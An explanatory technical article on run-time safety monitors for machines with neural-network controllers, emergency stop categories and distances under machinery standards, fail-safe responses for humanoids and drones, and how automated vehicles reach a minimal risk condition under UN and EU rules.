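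The standards organisation ASTM International adopted this design in F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as its first standard for run-time assurance (the general term for such designs) in unmanned aircraft. The standard allows several backup functions, such as one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. If two need to act at the same time, one experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may fly into forbidden airspace to avoid the ground. The second edition of F3269 also makes it possible to use monitors that adjust a command gradually instead of switching to a backup.

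### Calculating when to switch

For a robot driving straight towards an obstacle, the monitor has to compare the free space ahead with the distance the robot needs to stop. At speed *v*, with a total delay *t* and braking *a*, that distance is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The delay is 0.3 s, made up of 0.1 s until the next check, 0.1 s for sensing and computing, and 0.1 s for the brakes to respond. The robot covers 0.6 m during the delay and 1.0 m while braking, so the monitor has to act before the free space falls below 1.6 m.

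| Situation | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s on a dry floor | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 1.6 m |
| Complex controller accelerates at 1 m/s² during the delay | 0.65 m | 1.32 m | 1.97 m |
| Wet floor halves the braking | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.6 m |
| 4 m/s on a dry floor | 1.2 m | 4.0 m | 5.2 m |

The second row shows why the monitor has to allow for the worst the complex controller could do in the 0.3 s before the brakes engage. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this, which is to shrink the safe region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. The table's figures are for a stationary obstacle. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, they cover another 2.1 m in the 1.3 s it takes to stop, so the monitor has to act when the person is 3.7 m away.

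With a formula like this, engineers can work out the safe region in advance, so the monitor has little to compute. For more complicated machines, the formulas often describe a region smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also notes this weakness. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle. This copes better with a changing environment, but the predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

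Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that simulation checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup controller is safe. The monitor accepts a new command only if it comes with a backup plan that passes a check. If the next plan fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. In their simulations, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft never collided.

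Designers also have to decide when the monitor should hand control back to the complex controller. If it does so as soon as the machine is safe, the controller may repeat the same mistake and make the machine jerk between driving and braking. A latched monitor keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a person inspecting the machine.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses this method to supervise a human pilot. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a fixed escape manoeuvre, rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5g. It takes over when that path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

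The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground, much as false sensor readings led MCAS to push down the nose of the 737 MAX. Doing nothing is acceptable when a subsystem fails because the pilot can still fly the aircraft. A driverless vehicle has no such backup when its monitor fails, so it usually has to stop.

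### When the complex part is a neural network

A Simplex monitor does not depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller can be a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority without trying to make all of it verifiable. But the calculation for the robot assumes that the figure for the free space ahead is correct. If a neural network measures that space from camera images, any error it makes carries over into the monitor's calculation.

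Checking the network is difficult because there is no specification to check it against. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so engineers cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement (reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). Adding training examples to deal with one hazard may also change how the network handles another.

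The network's errors are also hard to detect. A crashed program trips the watchdog, but a network that misclassifies a worker as a shadow still delivers its answer on time, often with high confidence. A missed object is even harder to detect because, as *TRIM* (2026) explains, the network may produce no candidate object at all, which leaves no confidence score to examine.

Such errors are especially likely when an input differs from the training data. A robot trained in a bright warehouse may have to recognise a person in a reflective suit during a power cut, and its test results are a poor guide to what it will do. To detect unfamiliar inputs, engineers can run the training data through the network, record its activations (the numbers its internal units produce), and fit a statistical distribution to them. In operation, the monitor measures how far the current activations lie from that distribution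 and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set threshold. For networks that find objects with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, *TRIM* cites evidence that the early layers give a better signal than the final ones.

Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the network is, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. TR 5469 cautions that confidence figures need careful calibration before they can be read as probabilities, since a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer even after a tiny change to a familiar image. Networks can also read unfamiliar inputs correctly, so even a monitor that detected unfamiliarity perfectly would raise some false alarms. It would also miss the network's mistakes in ordinary scenes.

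Monitors have caught many errors in recent tests, but most of these tests were small or simulated. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which checks a system against formally specified safety rules, caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. At 95% confidence, 100 scenarios are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

*Dual Stress* (2026) tested whether an alarm comes early enough to help. The researchers took 85 simulated runs in which their monitor had raised an alarm before a collision, and repeated each with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The braking prevented 82 of the collisions. They had not yet tried braking at moments without an alarm, so the result does not show how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing.

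Simulated results may not carry over to real machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project on a robot arm that grasps space debris. Run-time monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced. Physical tests also revealed hardware limitations that had not shown up when the researchers checked the requirements in simulation.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers errors of this kind in cars because they can occur when nothing has broken. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) places the insufficiencies of both sensors and machine learning within the standard's scope. The developer has to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or a reflective surface, and then improve the design or restrict where the car may operate. The developer also has to test for hazardous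 scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, and keep looking for them after the car goes on sale. The standard leaves the developer to define how much remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the standard covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, design measures that control failures, testing, and the evidence for an assurance argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what developers should derive the safety requirements from, including a definition of the inputs the AI has to handle and any weaknesses that appear in operation. Which standards apply depends on the product. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) used only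 ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for an AI that estimates a battery's charge, but a system with complex sensors would also need ISO 21448.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for starting too late in the process. A carmaker may decide how many serious accidents per million hours it can accept, but someone must then convert that number into a permitted error rate for the network that detects pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this conversion has already been done. The paper argues that existing standards do not provide it for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. ISO/PAS 8800 may change, since ISO (2026) registered two new projects under the same number in February 2026, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements.

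TR 5469 dates from January 2024 and applies to any industry. It offers guidance but no requirements, so a developer cannot certify a product against it. It describes three designs for containing a network's errors: a backup without AI that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, a "safety cage" that confines the network's output to a safe range, and several networks that vote. For voting, it recommends using different teams, training data and sensors for each network, but the experiments with N-version programming are a reason not to assume that the networks will then fail independently. The report also notes that if a cage's limits are too simple, the whole system can behave like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI.

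The successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body, the first part sets requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, as a Simplex monitor does. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period for a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

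### When the monitor misses the same object

A monitor that takes its list of obstacles from the network it supervises will miss any obstacle the network misses. It may correctly calculate that the robot needs 1.6 m to stop but overestimate the free space ahead because the network missed an obstacle.

The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor data and a simpler detection method. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a driving simulator. Its monitor uses lidar and a geometric method that is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the method. Detection of low obstacles is guaranteed only at short range, so the guarantee of avoiding a collision holds only below a certain speed. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's driving on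 an empty road and replayed its commands with an obstacle in the lane. The car averaged one collision per run over ten runs without the monitor, and had none with it.

They also proved that a monitor loses its guarantee if it shares an early processing stage with the obstacle detector it supervises. Let *f*₁ be the probability that an error in the detector leads to a wrong driving command, and *f*₃ the probability that a fault in the shared stage also misleads the monitor. When both the stage and the detector are faulty, a separate monitor keeps the probability of a wrong command at zero, but sharing raises it to *f*₁*f*₃. If *f*₁ is 0.5 and *f*₃ is 0.2, one in ten such cases produces a wrong command.

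Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the lane markings that the network detects, because lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. This independence is weak, since both can still rely on the same camera, and a dirty lens could impair both at once. The proof excludes such cases by covering only faults in obstacle detection, and the tests assumed that all sensors worked and that no obstacle moved. A separate lidar protects against many of the network's mistakes, but dense fog could still keep both the lidar and the camera from detecting obstacles.

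### Needless stops

In the same experiments, a cautious monitor also stopped the car unnecessarily. When the researchers placed the obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the car completed every route without a monitor. With the lidar monitor it completed only 10%, because the monitor braked to a halt for the obstacle. When the monitor also used lane markings, it could respond to such obstacles by releasing the throttle, and the car completed 70% of its routes. Each figure comes from only ten runs. In a separate simulation, the monitor reported the missed obstacle to the planning software and let it choose a new path before resorting to the brakes. The car then completed 29 of 39 routes, even with the obstacle in its own lane.

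False alarms add up because monitors check so often. A robot that makes ten checks a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If 1% of those checks raise a false alarm, the robot gets 2,880 false alarms per shift. False alarms tend to come in runs, and a run may cause only one stop, so the robot would stop fewer than 2,880 times, but still far too often to be useful. Limiting false alarms to one per shift would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.00035% of checks.

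Some monitors miss almost all dangerous moments when they are set to raise few false alarms. *EvoEye* (2026) compared several monitors on simulated driving. One used the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. With its threshold set to flag 1% of safe moments, it detected none of the dangerous moments in one set of tests and 1.6% in another. The paper's own learned monitor did better, but it detected only 34.7% of dangerous scenarios when an alarm required ten consecutive warnings.

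Waiting for repeated warnings also uses up the time budget. At ten checks a second, the tenth warning comes 0.9 s after the first. The warehouse robot travels 1.8 m in that time and needs another 1.6 m to stop, so the first warning would have to come at 3.4 m.

People respond to false alarms by disabling the monitor. One pilot in the Auto GCAS studies said a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out when an intervention would feel justified, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From this they decided that a manoeuvre does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds remaining. Pilots can also choose a setting for low flying that has smaller safety margins but gives less protection.

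How sensitive a monitor should be depends on how bad a needless intervention is compared with a missed danger. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assesses a monitor by how much safety it adds and how much availability it takes away. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors can reopen at the slightest doubt because passengers can usually take the stairs. On a road, the intervention can itself be dangerous. A car that brakes for nothing can be hit from behind, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

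## Emergency stops for machines, robots and aircraft

When a monitor or a person triggers an emergency stop, the simplest response is to cut the machine's power. That is safe for a warehouse robot on a level floor, but a drone without power falls, and a robot arm may drop what it is holding. Engineers therefore choose the kind of stop when they design the machine.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, a page by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, applies these categories to the company's products.

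| Category | What the control system does | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Machines that come to rest quickly without power, or whose controls may have failed |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts power | Heavy or fast parts that would otherwise coast |
| 2 | Stops under control and leaves the power on | Short pauses, or holding a position |

A category 0 stop needs the fewest working parts, because a relay opens and the motors lose power even if the control software has crashed. But a heavy saw blade with no mechanical brake may spin for another ten seconds. A category 1 stop might halt the same blade in half a second by using the motor as a brake, but only if the motor's electronics still work. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a page about the company's motor drives, says that the controlled part of a category 1 stop is not a safety function.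 A common precaution is a timer that cuts the power after a set delay, whether or not the blade has stopped.

A category 2 stop lets a robot arm pause while a worker walks past and then resume from the same position. The motors still have power, so a fault could set the arm moving again while the worker is beside it. A separate safety function has to check that the arm stays still and cut the power if it moves.

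An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because both end with the power off. According to the *Safety manual for robot*, users of ABB's IRC5 and OmniCore controllers can select either. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* treats emergency stops as category 1 because they have to be quick. That is too general, since a machine with spring-loaded brakes that clamp when the power goes off may stop just as fast in category 0.

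### What an emergency stop has to do

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the requirements for emergency stops and has been under periodic review since October 2025. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. The machine must stop without creating new hazards, which may require a particular braking rate or shutdown sequence.

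The standard also requires designs that don't make the person pressing the button consider the consequences. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a conveyor has no time to work out whether a sudden stop will make a crane drop its load, so the designer has to solve that problem in advance.

An emergency stop button normally stops the whole machine, but the ISO standard allows it to stop a smaller section where stopping everything could create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. In a warehouse with a hundred robots, a button on one robot might stop only that robot, while a button on the wall stops every robot in the aisle. The standard requires each button's area of control to be clearly identifiable so that people can tell what it stops.

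Releasing the emergency stop button must not start the machine. It only allows a restart, which requires a separate start command. This extra step gives the person who releases the button a chance to check for colleagues who may be out of sight, such as someone who has climbed in to clear a jam. The standard still does not count an emergency stop as protection against unexpected start-up, so a maintenance worker has to isolate the machine from its power supply instead of relying on the button.

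Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop is a complementary measure, and designers may not use it as a substitute for guards or other safety functions, mainly because it depends on a person. If a worker takes one second to notice a robot approaching at 2 m/s and press the button, the robot travels two metres before it begins to brake. Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, ranks the emergency stop below technical safeguards for the same reason. The button is still worth having, and the EU Machinery Regulation requires one on most machines. But an autonomous robot often works where nobody is watching it, so it also needs sensors that trigger a stop by themselves.

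### How stopping time sets the distance

A sensor has to detect a person early enough for the machine to stop before they reach it. ISO 13855 gives a formula for the distance this takes. The 2010 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019) reprints, writes it as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*.

*S* is the minimum distance between the sensor's detection zone and the danger, and *K* is a person's approach speed, normally 1.6 m/s for walking. For a hand reaching in at close range, *K* is 2 m/s. *T* is the total time from detection until the danger has ended. A light curtain detects a person who interrupts its row of light beams. If it reacts in 0.03 s and the machine takes another 0.47 s to stop, *T* is 0.5 s and the first term is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m.

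The allowance *C* covers how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. A curtain with closely spaced beams detects a fingertip almost at once, but an arm can pass between widely spaced beams without breaking any. The standard therefore adds 850 mm, the usual figure for an arm's reach, for a curtain with widely spaced beams. For a curtain that detects objects of *d* millimetres, where *d* is at most 40, the allowance is 8(*d* − 14) millimetres, with a minimum of zero.

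| Safeguard | Allowance *C* | Distance *S* when *T* = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain that detects a 14 mm object | 0 | 0.80 m |
| Light curtain that detects a 30 mm object | 0.13 m | 0.93 m |
| Light curtain that detects only objects above 40 mm and up to 70 mm | 0.85 m | 1.65 m |
| Laser scanner sweeping 0.2 m above the floor | 1.12 m | 1.92 m |
| Pressure-sensitive mat on the floor | 1.20 m | 2.00 m |

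The scanner and the mat need a large allowance because they detect a person's legs or feet, and an outstretched arm may be well ahead of the feet.

Stopping time strongly affects factory layout. The saw blade that coasts for ten seconds would need a light curtain at least 16 m away, while one that stops in half a second under a category 1 stop needs 0.8 m. If brake wear adds 0.1 s, the required distance grows by 0.16 m, and a curtain bolted to the floor at the original distance is too close. The standard recommends monitoring the brakes or checking them regularly.

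ISO replaced this edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as *S* = *K* × *T* + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*. *D*<sub>DS</sub> replaces *C* and covers reaching over, through or under the detection zone, whichever lets the person reach furthest. *Z* adds a margin for factors such as measurement error and fading brakes.

The new edition also covers machines that move towards the person, by adding the distance the machine travels before it stops. When a person walks towards the warehouse robot, the distances that the person and the robot travel before the robot stops add up to the 3.7 m at which its monitor had to act. The standard then adds allowances for reach and uncertainty.

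The formula in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) applies only to people aged 14 and over, and excludes running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 4 m/s covers 2 m in half a second, but the formula allows for only 0.8 m. These exclusions are reasonable for a factory with trained staff, but a delivery robot on a pavement will meet running children.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

Many robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that lock the joints when the power fails, so the arm stays up, but its gripper may not hold. An electromagnet releases a steel plate as soon as its current stops, and a suction cup lets go when its vacuum pump stops. According to Leuze, a vertical axis without a brake can sink under its own weight even after a machine has safely shut off its compressed air. ISO 13850 notes that magnetic clamps and brakes may need to keep working during an emergency stop. Designers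 can also use a gripper that a spring holds closed, so it needs power only to open.

Locked joints can also be a hazard. If a robot arm has pinned someone against a table, a stop that freezes the arm keeps them pinned, and rescuers may be very reluctant to restart it. They need a way to release the brakes by hand, and somebody has to support the arm while they do it, or it will drop onto the person.

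A surgeon controls a surgical robot from a console, moving instruments that enter the patient through small incisions. If the robot's arms went limp, an instrument could tear tissue, and if a clamp on a blood vessel opened, the patient could bleed. Holding the arms and instruments still is better for the first few seconds, but the patient cannot stay under anaesthetic indefinitely. Staff at the table must be able to open the instrument's jaws by hand, withdraw it and continue the operation without the robot. The system reaches a safe state only when the instruments are out and the surgical team has taken over. A backup battery helps keep the camera image available until then.

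### Robots that have to balance

A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture, so a category 0 stop makes it collapse. A rough model of the fall is a rigid rod of length *L* toppling about its base. The tip hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 m tall this is about 7 m/s, and anyone within 1.7 m could be hit. A safety distance calculated from the robot's walking speed alone would not account for the fall.

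The obvious alternative is a category 1 stop, in which the robot lowers itself to a stable position before the control system cuts the power. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. In the rod model, if a robot topples after lowering itself to a height of one metre, it reaches only one metre and its tip hits the floor at 5.4 m/s.

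But kneeling takes time and requires working motors, sensors and software. A robot with a broken knee motor may be unable to kneel, and one in mid-stride may first have to finish the step. The probability of reaching a stable stance, which Sun and colleagues use to decide whether a humanoid can still stop, therefore matters as much as the stopping time. Designers also have to decide what the emergency button should do when the controlled descent fails, because cutting the power makes the robot fall, while leaving it on lets a faulty robot keep moving its limbs.

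Existing standards do not settle these questions. BSI, the British standards body, made its case for a new standard by explaining that ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites. It said companies were already using such machines. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

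The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to *Robotics*, its ISO catalogue entry. This includes robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The standard applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It was a working draft in June 2025 and had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. It must still go through at least a public enquiry before publication. DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard. A second part will deal with how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

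China has moved faster on some points. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) interview with one of the drafters, the standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people and require the robot to update its joint and posture data at least 200 times a second. The speed limit shortens the distance the robot covers while stopping, but it does much less to reduce the impact of a fall, because most of the speed at impact comes from the robot's height.

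### Drones and other aircraft

A drone can hover for a while after a fault, but its battery will run out, so every response ends with the drone on the ground. The responses differ in where it comes down and how hard it lands.

Return-to-home suits a drone that has lost its radio link but otherwise works. The drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to its take-off point and lands. To do this safely, it needs a reliable position, enough charge for the trip and a height setting that clears every building and crane on the way. If the pilot launched it from a boat that has since moved, the take-off point may be open water.

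A controlled landing is quicker. The drone descends where it is, or at a nearby site the operator chose before the flight. This works well when the battery is low, but it is a poor choice above a motorway. If the drone has also lost satellite navigation, wind can carry it sideways as it descends.

Flight termination ends the flight at once, usually by stopping the motors and releasing a parachute if there is one. Some fixed-wing drones instead move their control surfaces to enter a steep spiral. The operator accepts a crash to prevent something worse, such as an out-of-control drone heading for an airport. Termination has to work even when the flight computer has failed, so it needs its own electronics and power supply. If it relies on a radio command, the link also needs protection against intruders.

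The best emergency response for a drone depends on who is below it. Stopping the motors may harm nobody over empty farmland but could kill someone in a crowd, so a damaged drone that can still steer should usually try to get clear of people first. European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which rates the risk on the ground by the drone's size and speed and by how many people it flies over. The operator must also keep a buffer around the flight area where the drone can come down. A simple rule is to make the buffer at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground.

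A parachute makes the impact gentler but the landing point harder to predict. Suppose a 5 kg drone is flying at 15 m/s, 100 m above the ground, when its motors stop. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for 4.5 s, lands 68 m further on and hits the ground with about 5,500 joules. With a parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s, it takes 20 s to land. In an 8 m/s wind it drifts 160 m, well outside a 100 m buffer, but hits with only about 220 joules. The parachute is clearly better over a town. If the drone is above an empty field with a busy road 120 m downwind, letting it fall may be safer.

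Parachutes also fail. In May 2019 a delivery drone flying for Swiss Post got into trouble over Zurich and released its parachute, but the connecting line broke. The drone hit the ground about 50 metres from a group of young children.

An aircraft with people on board cannot use flight termination, so its equivalent of an emergency stop is a landing. Garmin's Autoland, available on some small aircraft, chooses an airport, radios air traffic control, lands and stops the engines. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The system had activated automatically, and the pilots, who were conscious, let it finish the landing.

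### A general standard for fail-safe design

IEEE 7009-2024 is meant to cover fail-safe design for all autonomous systems. *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the IEEE request that started the project, argued that systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, and that developers need clear technical criteria for ending such operations safely and consistently. This reasoning fits a runaway warehouse robot well, but it fits a humanoid or a drone less well because ending the operation can itself cause harm.

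IEEE (2024) published the finished standard in July 2024 and offers it free through its GET Program. It covers methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, and is meant for developers, users and regulators. It calls for mechanisms designed in a "robust, transparent, and accountable manner". Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote the standard, describes it in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* as a framework based on requirements.

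The 2017 request was for procedures to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong", with instructions for improving systems that did badly. The published scope includes neither the scale nor the certification. This omission suggests that the working group gave up on grading as a central aim, although a scope statement does not list everything in a standard.

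A single scale would have let buyers compare two robots as they compare the energy ratings of two refrigerators, but it would have been hard to define. One robot might stop safely after almost any fault but take three seconds, while another stops in half a second but only if its main computer still works. Which stop is stronger depends on which faults are likely and how close people come to the robot. The integrity levels of IEC 61508 avoid part of this problem because they grade one safety function against one hazard, not a whole machine.

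There is little public evidence that developers use the standard. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) outlined two example uses, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one, but the standard was still a draft at the time. The working group has released a list of 505 publications as its evidence base. Wallace warns that a listed publication did not necessarily influence the standard. The list also does not show whether systems built to the standard fail more safely than others. The group is now working on a companion standard, P7009.1, about how to intervene when a system in operation behaves abnormally.

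## How automated vehicles stop, and when stopping does harm

An automated vehicle has to drive itself to a standstill, because cutting the power while it is moving would leave it rolling through traffic. The state it tries to reach is called the minimal risk condition, and the driving that leads to it is the minimal risk manoeuvre. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from a European project on automated driving, defines the condition as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash.

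The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that J3016 places safety outside its scope and that the stopped state need not be the least risky one. The level of automation determines who has to bring the car to that state. At Level 3, a person on board must be ready to take over when prompted, whereas a Level 4 system has to manage without help.

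*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a car to begin the stopping manoeuvre. Many arise during normal use, such as a dead sensor, a power failure, a lost radio link or sudden ice. Others arise when the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. The rest are events that the designers did not plan for, including passengers who interfere with the controls. A dead sensor and a lost radio link both require the car to stop, but a car that has lost its radio link can still sense the road ahead.

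### From the traffic lane to a parking space

The safer the stopping place, the more of the car has to keep working.

| Where the car stops | What must still work | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, without steering | Brakes and their power supply | Drifting out of the lane on a bend |
| In its own lane | Brakes, steering and some way to locate the lane | Traffic from behind |
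| On the shoulder | All of this, plus sensors facing sideways and backwards and software that can change lanes | A shoulder that is narrow or already occupied |
| At an exit or in a parking space | Nearly the whole driving system for several minutes, perhaps at low speed | A second fault on the way |

ISO (2024) covers the first three rows in its standard 23793-1, which separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder and sets out when a car may change from one type to the other. The type of stop directly affects cost. A car that only has to stop in its lane after a power failure needs about ten seconds of backup power for the brakes and steering. If it has to reach the next exit, the backup must also power the computers and sensors, and it must last for minutes.

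Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because different faults leave different equipment working. The car would aim for the best condition it could still reach.

Stopping in the lane is much more dangerous when traffic is fast. A driver approaching from behind at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 163 m to stop, compared with 37 m at 50 km/h. Kröger and Brettin therefore treat a car halted in a motorway lane as a case for immediate action, while city drivers often encounter stationary cars and have more chance to avoid them.

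A car can also make things worse by stopping without regard to its surroundings. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should not be called "minimal risk" unless the vehicle has first analysed its environment. Braking without this analysis may end in an acceptable place, but so may any other manoeuvre.

### What three regulations require

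Most countries outside North America base their vehicle rules on United Nations regulations, which governments negotiate at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles, which may have nobody at the wheel. UN Regulation No. 185 would cover both kinds. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of participating countries object.

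| | UN R157 | EU 2022/1426 | UN R185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Ask the driver to take over | The system stops the vehicle itself | Depends on whether the feature relies on a fallback user |
| Waiting time | At least 10 s, except after a severe failure | None, as there may be no driver | Left to the manufacturer's design |
| Braking | Aim for no more than 4 m/s² | Aim for no more than 4 m/s² | The process is not fixed |
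| Where to stop | Normally in the lane | The safest possible place | The end state is not fixed |

At 130 km/h, the highest speed R157 allows, a car covers 361 m during the ten-second waiting time and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². The system therefore has to keep driving for more than half a kilometre after it has established that it cannot continue, and must remain fail-operational for about 19 seconds. If a severe failure makes this impossible, it may start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder. The ordinary braking limit protects the traffic behind, since 4 m/s² is roughly half of what good brakes achieve on a dry road.

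The figures for the EU regulation come from its original 2022 text. The regulation has no counterpart to the ten-second wait. According to Kröger and Brettin, it allows a stopped vehicle to move again only after the vehicle's own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a person to be involved before the car resumes driving. Neither document explains how to get the car off the road if the cause remains, and Kröger and Brettin found no such instructions in the German, Swiss or American rules either.

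R185 uses a different and more modest term, "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks these negotiations, lists amendments that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in the last places where it remained. According to the summary of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulation sets out when a vehicle has to reach this condition but does not prescribe how it gets there or the end state. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and the examples range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

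This follows from the regulation's general approach, which, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. A fixed rule such as "always leave the lane" would be easy to test, but dangerous for a car with a failed side sensor. The flexible rule depends more on what the manufacturer and the approval authority consider safe. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that neither R157 nor the EU regulation defines safety or risk, although both require evidence that the system is free of "unreasonable safety risks".

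### Whether a stop in an unsafe place counts

Bryant Walker Smith, an American law scholar, argued in a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the current definition is too lenient. In his example, a collision with a deer destroys the sensors on one side of a driverless car. The engine, brakes and steering still work and the shoulder is empty, but the system cannot check whether the way there is clear, so it stops in the lane.

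Under J3016, what counts as a minimal risk condition varies with the failure, so the stop in the lane may qualify. Smith proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best stop the damaged system can manage, and the *expected* condition is the stop a working system could have made with the same vehicle on the same road. In the deer example, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, which the system failed to reach. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected.

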